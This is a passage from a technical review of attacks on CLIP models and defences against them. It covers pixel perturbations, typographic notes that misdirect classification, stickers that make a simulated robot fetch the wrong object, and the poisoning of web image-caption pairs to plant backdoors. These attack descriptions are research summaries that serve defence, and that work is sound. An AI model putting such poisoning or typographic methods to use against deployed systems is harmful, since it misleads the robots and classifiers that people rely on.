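Only the attacks computed on ResNet-152 seem to favour CLIP. Under these attacks, the label-trained ResNet-50 lost about 20 points and CLIP's version lost less than 6, while neither vision transformer lost much. However, ResNet-152 is also an ImageNet classifier with a very similar design, so its weaknesses are likely to match those of the label-trained network. An attacker who computed the changes on another CLIP model might well see the reverse.

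The results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. Under the attack that uses only outputs, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept more accuracy than the label-trained one (17.7% against 1.1%), but CLIP's ViT-B/32 kept less (61.1% against 87.3%). The label-trained ViT-B/16 kept 91.1% accuracy under the twelve-step attack but 0% under DeepFool, another gradient-based attack. Since DeepFool always fools this network, it isn't robust, and the 91.1% probably reflects gradient masking or a fault in the twelve-step attack. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP as more vulnerable on both datasets, but their figures support this much better for ImageNet.

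They also tested whether prompt wording matters by searching automatically for prompts that improved ImageNet accuracy, which produced phrases such as "lovely picture show the". With these prompts, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 31.9% under the attack that uses only outputs, up from 30.5%, but still fell to zero under the twelve-step attack. This result would be expected if the weakness lies in the image encoder, since a prompt changes only the text embeddings.

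The benchmark compares finished models, which differ in their training images and much else besides supervision, so it doesn't show that captions made CLIP easier to attack. It does rule out the stronger conjecture that learning from language is enough to make a model resist attacks.

### More training data

CLIP's advantage under distribution shift comes largely from its varied training images, so more data might also make models harder to attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack.

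Attacks succeeded 3.2 points less often, on average, against models trained on ten times as much data. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and attacks succeeded 13.4 points less often against models with ten times as many parameters. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of size fell only to 12.5. Going from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to 2 billion is a little over three tenfold increases, which would lower the success rate by about 10 points on the first estimate of data's effect and 1.5 on the second.

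Language supervision made no obvious difference to robustness. On average, attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time against contrastive models such as CLIP and SigLIP, 28.4% against self-supervised models and 34.3% against models trained on labels. The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million selected images without captions and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Most CLIP models were less robust than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of web data is the reason.

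The changes in these tests included shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, blurred images from ImageNet-C and artistic renditions from ImageNet-R. None was a pixel attack of the kind used by Fort and by Wang and colleagues. They had no perturbation budget, and nobody fitted them to a particular model. Most are closer to distribution shift than to deliberate attack, so they can't show whether more data would help against an attacker who uses the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as future work.

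### How many images CLIP assigns to one category

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric explanation for adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). A model may assign so many strange images to "cat" that every photograph of a dog is very close to some of them. To test this, they estimated the dimension of the set of images that a model confidently assigns to one category.

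For CLIP, they counted an image as a confident match if its cosine with the text was at least 0.6. They collected samples by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the image reached that threshold. From the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions, they then computed the participation ratio:

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, d is 2. If the variances in the three directions are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, d is about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

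For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the samples had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. The samples looked like noise to people. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as the real prompts, so the size of the set depends little on what the text means.

The figure for a label-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet was over 130,000. The comparison is rough, because Salvatore and colleagues defined confidence as a probability for the classifier and as a cosine for CLIP. Still, there is no sign that learning from captions makes the set smaller.

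The figure of 20 describes collections of natural photographs. The researchers use it as a stand-in for human perception, but they didn't measure which images people would accept as a bedroom. People also recognise drawings and noisy pictures, though accounting for noise alone wouldn't close the gap. If pixel values in photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding clearly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the ratio only from 20 to about 27.

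The way the samples were collected matters more. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum before any optimisation. If a small change is enough to reach the threshold, the samples keep nearly all of that variety. The estimate may therefore mostly show that CLIP has confident matches near almost any noise image, rather than that these matches fill the space. The threshold is also about twice the cosine of 0.3 that a matching photograph typically reaches, so the set excludes ordinary photographs.

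Nor does a high dimension by itself put the set close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate their idea with an ellipsoid of d dimensions and effective radius R in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The distance depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. For a large ellipsoid, the distance falls steeply as d grows. If R is close to 0, the formula gives D/6 for every d, which is the average squared distance between two random images. So even a tiny ball with full dimension is far from nearly all images.

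The researchers found the pattern they predicted among 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 of 3,072 for the most robust ones, and a few samples from those networks were recognisable as horses or dogs. Adversarial training could produce both the lower-dimensional sets and the higher robust accuracy, so this doesn't establish that one causes the other. Reducing the dimension directly and then attacking the network would be a better test.

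### Words written in the picture

Captions often repeat words that appear in the photograph, such as the name on a shop or a bottle. A model that recognises those words can more easily match a photograph to its caption, so CLIP's training rewards learning to read text in images.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and that writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

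A typographic attack uses this ability. In the best-known example, CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but when someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, CLIP answered "iPod" with near certainty. The attacker needs no gradients or other access to the model. The change is plainly visible, so a perturbation budget doesn't describe it.

Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by writing a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels.

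| Text written on the image | Intended category | Images that changed to it |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The words "trash" and "meow" work in these attacks, although neither is the name of an ImageNet category, because CLIP connects each written word with a category that people associate with it. The same research found that CLIP's units form a rough hierarchy like ImageNet's. For example, a unit for birds supports the answers "bald eagle", "magpie" and "stork". CLIP therefore represented relations between concepts, and some of these relations gave attackers more words to choose from.

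Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with label-trained models by writing the name of a random wrong category eight times on every ImageNet validation photograph.

| Network and training | Accuracy with writing | Changed to the written category |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 68.7% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/32, labels | 75.0% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 45.1% | 13.1% |

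The label-trained ResNet-50 was wrong on 31.3% of these pictures. Its answer matched the written word on 0.03% of them, the rate expected if its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 categories. The writing covered part of the object, but its meaning did not affect that network's answers. CLIP's ResNet-50 answered with the written word more than a thousand times as often. This is the only kind of attack where the evidence points clearly to language supervision as the source of the weakness.

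### Better prompts and pixels against text

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah objected to the claim that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod, because the classifier has to complete a caption with one name from a list, and none of the names describes an apple with a note on it. Gwern Branwen replied with demonstrations in which better prompts greatly reduced the effect, and Shah took these as evidence that CLIP represents both the apple and the paper.

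This reply is probably right about what the embedding contains, but it is only a partial remedy, because someone has to anticipate the attack and offer a suitable description. Wang and colleagues tested automatically chosen prompts that were not designed with writing in mind, and these raised the success rate for ResNet-50 from 40.4% to 44.9%. The 95.4% success rate for "trash" came from a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, which uses no prompts, so the written word strongly influences the image embedding itself.

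Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, compared the two kinds of attack in March 2021. Pasting a handwritten note with the correct category name on every CIFAR-10 test image raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but small pixel changes still flipped the answer easily. Adding a new note switched it back, another pixel attack flipped it again, and this could continue, with the latest change deciding the answer. Changing only the note's pixels often failed, while changing only the pixels around it worked almost as well as changing the whole picture. Very high accuracy on unaltered images is therefore a poor guide to how small a change can make a model fail.

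### Typographic attacks since 2025

Typographic attacks still work on more recent models and on physical objects. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites SCAM, a test with real handwritten notes in which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26 percentage points. SigLIP is vulnerable too, so replacing the softmax loss with a sigmoid hasn't solved the problem. The paper also cites CHAI, an attack that optimises the wording and appearance of signs and succeeded more than 87% of the time against drones and ground vehicles guided by vision-language models.

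Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere. They placed stickers with the name of the requested object around the rooms. When a sticker appeared in the same part of the camera image as another object, CLIP could give that object the name on the sticker, and the robot stored the name in its map of the house. The error persisted after the sticker was out of view, and the robot sometimes delivered the wrong object.

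The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes. The robot often fails without any attack, so the researchers chose these 59 from 1,199 episodes because they could attribute a failure in them to the stickers. They had also modified the robot's software so that CLIP could override its usual object detector, which doesn't respond to writing in this way. The result shows that a robot can fail this way when it relies on CLIP to name objects, but it doesn't measure how many robots are at risk.

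Some defences directly target CLIP's ability to read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components of CLIP's image encoder that make it sensitive to writing and suppresses them without retraining. Iranmanesh and Liu explain that these are a small set of attention heads, mostly in the later layers, which pass information about text to the final image embedding. Switching them off reduces the errors the attacks cause but doesn't eliminate them. The reduction is further evidence that the weakness comes from reading. The defence also makes CLIP less useful for recognising street signs or brand names.

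### Planted training pairs

An attacker can also interfere before training starts. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis added false image-text pairs to the three-million-image version of Conceptual Captions. Three pairs, or 0.0001% of the collection, could make the trained model misclassify one particular image as a category of their choice. With about 300 pairs, they could plant a backdoor that made the model misclassify any picture with a small patch added. Such attacks are practical because CLIP trains on captions from the open web, where anyone can publish a picture with a misleading caption, and nobody checks the captions one by one. The danger comes from this lack of checking rather than from the use of language. Labels that a program extracts from web pages would have the same problem, while captions written and reviewed by people would be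 harder to poison.

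## Adversarial training with text as the target

Ordinary CLIP models fail under tiny adversarial pixel changes, even though their embeddings encode many relations between categories. Those relations might still help a model trained to resist attacks. Several groups have tested this by training models to match attacked images with different targets: a class name, a caption, several descriptions or a branch of a category tree.

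### The search for an attack and the correction

Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), target) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and δ is the attacker's change to the image x. Training proceeds as follows.

1. Search for the change δ that most raises the current model's loss within the perturbation budget. In practice this means a few steps of projected gradient descent.
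2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
3. Repeat with the next batch. Each batch needs a new search, because the updated model may have different weaknesses.

The target determines what the attack pushes the image away from in the first step and what training pulls the image back towards in the second.

A ten-step search makes each update take roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, so researchers rarely train CLIP this way from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a pretrained model for a few passes over the data, usually changing only the image encoder. Most fine-tune on ImageNet and then attack the model on other datasets to test whether the robustness extends to categories it was not fine-tuned on.

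### Class names or the original embedding

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the first such method, TeCoA, in 2022. It embeds the category names with CLIP's frozen text encoder and uses cross-entropy to match each attacked image with the name of its category. The target is one-hot, but the name embeddings reflect how the categories are related. If "husky" and "malamute" have similar embeddings, moving an image's embedding towards one also moves it closer to the other.

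FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), uses neither text nor labels. With f₀ for the original image encoder, its loss is

‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

In FARE, the attack moves the image's embedding as far as it can from the original CLIP embedding, and training pulls it back. This target also contains relations between categories, since CLIP places photographs of huskies near photographs of malamutes. Comparing TeCoA with FARE therefore doesn't test whether relations help.

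*Quality Text, Robust Vision* compares TeCoA and FARE on a ViT-B/16 model, using the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On ImageNet, which both methods used for training, robust accuracy was 32.8% for TeCoA and 20.0% for FARE. On 16 other datasets, average robust accuracy was 21.8% for TeCoA and 22.4% for FARE, while average accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 43.3% for TeCoA and 50.3% for FARE. The paper concludes that TeCoA overfits to ImageNet's categories.

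PCAM, a dataset of tissue images in two categories, distorts these averages. FARE's model scored 48.0% on it both with and without the attack, presumably because it gave every image the same answer. No attack can lower the score of such a model. Without PCAM, TeCoA has the higher average robust accuracy, 21.8% to FARE's 20.7%.

### Full captions

QT-AFT, the method that *Quality Text, Robust Vision* proposes, adds captions to FARE. A captioning model called InternVL described each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. The loss is

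‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² + λ · (contrastive loss between x + δ and its caption)

with λ = 10. The researchers also trained a version that replaced the caption term with TeCoA's loss on category names.

| Training loss | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust, 16 datasets | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| FARE and category names | 49.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| FARE and captions | 51.6% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

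Training with captions instead of category names raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points on the unfamiliar datasets but lowered it by 7.3 points on ImageNet. This is the most direct comparison of captions and labels under attack, because both versions used the same images and the same budget. The gain also held under other settings. Robust accuracy with captions ranged from 24.4% to 25.8% as λ varied, and was 24.7% with a smaller captioning model.

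It is less clear why captions helped. They describe backgrounds, colours and other objects as well as the category. The caption loss also compares an image with the 128 captions in its batch, while the label loss compares it with all 1,000 names. InternVL also learned from much data outside ImageNet, and its captions may include some of that information.

The researchers tested which words matter by deleting some of them. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, and they infer that describing properties such as colour and shape makes the model more robust. But captions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, so differences of a point or so between versions may be noise.

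With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, captions seemed to bring no benefit. Average robust accuracy on 12 datasets was 24.7% for QT-AFT, 25.0% for TeCoA and 25.5% for FARE. This ordering is again due to one dataset, PCAM. Without it, the averages are 24.3%, 22.9% and 23.5%, so QT-AFT leads FARE by only 0.8 points.

### Captions from the web

*Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts FLYP, the fine-tuning method of Goyal and colleagues, to adversarial training. The resulting method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image-text pairs from LAION instead of ImageNet. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss, so the attack alters all the images in a batch together to make them as hard as possible to match with their captions.

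At a perturbation budget of 1/255, AdvFLYP averaged 34.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on 14 datasets, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 54.3% compared with 51.4%. AdvFLYP was then trained with penalties that keep the attacked images' embeddings and predictions close to those of the original CLIP and of the unaltered images. This raised robust accuracy by another 2.8 points, to 37.7%, which is about as much as the gain from replacing labelled ImageNet photographs with captioned web images.

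That change combined new text, new images and a new loss, but two further experiments help separate their effects. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss with template captions on ImageNet, the model was no more robust than with earlier methods. When they used captions from a captioning model on ImageNet, robustness improved, but less than with the web pairs. So the loss alone apparently doesn't help, descriptive text helps somewhat, and more varied images help further. This resembles the evidence on distribution shift, where the choice of training images also matters a great deal.

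### Several descriptions of each category

Text can describe a whole category, not just one picture as a caption does. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that target the single phrase "A photo of a [label]". For six kinds of animal, the attacks always lowered an image's similarity to that phrase, but lowered its similarity to richer descriptions only 64.8% of the time. A model trained on such attacks might learn to resist them only for that phrase.

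The SAFT method uses a language model to describe what each category looks like and keeps the five descriptions closest to the category's name. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to all five, and training raises it again. Some descriptions relate categories to each other directly, such as one that compares the platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, and tested it on 15 other datasets at an attack strength of 1/255. They built SAFT on the loss of an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, which uses text to keep the model's attention on the relevant parts of an image.

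| Method | Clean | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 23.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% | 30.1% |

SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.2 under AutoAttack. This suggests that much of the gain comes from gradient masking.

Other tests of TGA-ZSR make this more worrying. Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and measured 37.9% under projected gradient descent but 0.07% under AutoAttack, also at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports 15.8% under projected gradient descent at 4/255 and 0.2% under another gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues found 28.9% under AutoAttack, perhaps because the training set was different. Even so, SAFT inherits TGA-ZSR's loss, so other groups should attack SAFT before anyone relies on its figures. With a larger CLIP model, SAFT's reported robust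 accuracy also equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places on three datasets, so either the attack did nothing or the figures contain an error.

It is also unclear whether several descriptions are better than one. Averaged over Tiny-ImageNet and three of the other datasets, robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR, which uses a single template, averaged 47.1% on the same four datasets. That is higher than the result with three descriptions, which suggests that richer descriptions don't steadily improve training.

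When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead, SAFT preserved more of CLIP's clean accuracy than TeCoA did (63.1% against 53.6%), but it was slightly less robust under projected gradient descent (30.8% against 31.3%).

### Superclasses from a category tree

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether category relations help a model resist attack, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. They trained CLIP on the original base classes and on broader groups, or superclasses. A wolf, for example, is also a canine, a carnivore and a mammal. Their method has four steps.

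1. Follow each ImageNet category up the WordNet tree for five levels, and write a text prompt for every level.
2. Average the embeddings of a category's images in the batch, then average the categories that share a parent, and so on upwards. This gives an image embedding for each superclass.
3. Search for pixel changes that raise a weighted sum of the losses at all levels. The base class has a weight of 1 and the broadest level a weight of 1/6.
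4. Update the image encoder, and also the last layer of the text encoder, to lower the loss.

The target at each level is still one-hot, and the relations between categories come from having several levels. Mistaking a husky for a malamute is an error only at the base level, while mistaking it for a lorry is an error at almost every level.

The method also replaces ordinary distance with hyperbolic distance, measured inside a ball. General concepts belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is more room for the branches of a tree. If two embeddings lie at the same distance η from the centre with an angle θ between them, the distance between them is

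d = (1/√r) · arcosh( 1 + 4rη²(1 − cos θ) / (1 − rη²)² )

where the ball has radius 1/√r. Take r = 1 and two embeddings at a right angle. As η grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the straight-line distance between them grows from 0.71 to 1.27, but the hyperbolic distance grows from 1.68 to 5.20.

Dong and colleagues prove that the margin between a correct and a wrong category can grow without limit near the edge of the ball. They argue that having different margins at different levels makes the training attacks more general and the model more robust.

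The proof doesn't show that an attacker needs a larger pixel change, so the margin alone is not evidence of robustness, as with label smoothing. A given small movement of an image's embedding covers more hyperbolic distance near the edge. At η = 0.9, it covers about four times as much as at η = 0.5, while the margin in the example is only about three times as large.

### Base classes and superclasses under attack

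At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the full method reached 62.1% clean accuracy and 42.7% under AutoAttack, averaged over ImageNet and 14 other datasets. TeCoA reached 52.6% and 37.6%. The strongest earlier method in the comparison reached 61.7% and 42.2%, only about half a point lower on each measure.

Another experiment by Dong and colleagues is more informative about the conjecture. They added superclasses to TeCoA using ordinary averages and distances. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack.

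| Training | Base classes: clean | Base classes: robust | Superclasses: clean | Superclasses: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| With superclasses | 53.2% | 38.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |
| Full hyperbolic method | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

Adding superclasses raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points on superclasses but by only 0.5 on base classes. Attacks could still make the model mistake a husky for something else almost as easily, but the wrong answer was more often another dog. Part of the superclass gain came from better recognition of unaltered images, where accuracy rose by 6.5 points.

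The full method's larger gain on base classes also came with a large rise in clean accuracy. Under attack, TeCoA kept 71% of its clean accuracy on base classes and the full method kept 69%. So the full method recognised more clean images, but the attack fooled it on a slightly larger share of them.

Several other changes could explain this improvement. The full method trains part of the text encoder, which TeCoA leaves frozen, and it also perturbs the text during training. Leaving out the text perturbations lowered robust accuracy by about 0.9 points. Extra penalties that keep the embeddings at suitable depths added about 2 points. Searching for attacks at all levels instead of only the base level added 2.5 points, which is the best evidence that the tree itself helped. But attacking several losses at once may work better for training even if the groups are meaningless. Replacing WordNet's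 groups with random ones would test this, as would running the hyperbolic method without any superclasses.

In the same experiment, when the researchers made attacks against superclasses and then tested base classes on the altered images, the full method scored 63.3%, higher than its 62.1% on unaltered images. This is odd because an effective attack should lower accuracy.

### Why the papers' figures can't be ranked together

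The table gives each paper's results for TeCoA and for the best version of its own method under AutoAttack.

| Study | Budget | Datasets | TeCoA: clean | TeCoA: robust | New method: clean | New method: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | 4/255 | 16 | 43.3% | 21.8% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Xing and colleagues | 1/255 | 14 | 51.4% | 32.2% | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/255 | 15 | 43.1% | 23.6% | 55.3% | 30.1% |
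| Dong and colleagues | 1/255 | 15 | 52.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% | 42.7% |

All three studies at 1/255 used the same CLIP model, ViT-B/32, yet TeCoA's robust accuracy varies by 14 points. Some of the variation comes from the training data, since Zhang and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and some from the choice of test datasets.

Differences in the attacks probably matter as well. FARE scored 37.2% in Dong and colleagues' tests and 21.0% in Xing and colleagues', although its clean accuracy was nearly the same in both. Undefended CLIP also did better in Dong and colleagues' tests, where it kept 10.6% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 0.8% under 10 steps in Xing and colleagues'. More steps should make an attack stronger, so Dong and colleagues' attack may have been weaker in some other way. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that attacks are much stronger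 when computed with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, so numerical precision can matter too.

Xing and colleagues also mention defences that work at test time, without retraining CLIP. These defences especially need testing with adaptive attacks, because an extra step before classification can hide a model's gradients, as the added front end did in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*.

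### The cost of resistance

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the drop grows with the budget. The table shows results for Dong and colleagues' method, trained and tested at the same budget. Undefended CLIP had a clean accuracy of 64.9% on these datasets.

| Budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62.1% | 42.7% |
| 2/255 | 52.3% | 29.5% |
| 3/255 | 44.3% | 20.0% |
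| 4/255 | 38.8% | 14.7% |

At 4/255, the model loses 26 points of clean accuracy and still fails on about 85% of attacked images. Training at a small budget doesn't solve the problem, since AdvFLYP models trained at 1/255 kept only about 4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

The loss of accuracy also varies across kinds of images. Xing and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images from ImageNet and four of its shifted versions. They compared undefended CLIP with AdvFLYP, including its penalties, and with PMG-AFT, which adds a penalty to TeCoA to keep predictions close to the original CLIP's.

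| Test set | Undefended CLIP | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% |

PMG-AFT was slightly more accurate than undefended CLIP on ImageNet but lost more than half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Part of that loss could come from fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, which reduces robustness to distribution shift even when the training includes no attacks. AdvFLYP's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell almost as far, and ImageNet's labels can't explain that loss because AdvFLYP trained on web images with captions. Both models resist small pixel changes much better than undefended CLIP but are worse at recognising unusual, unaltered photographs.
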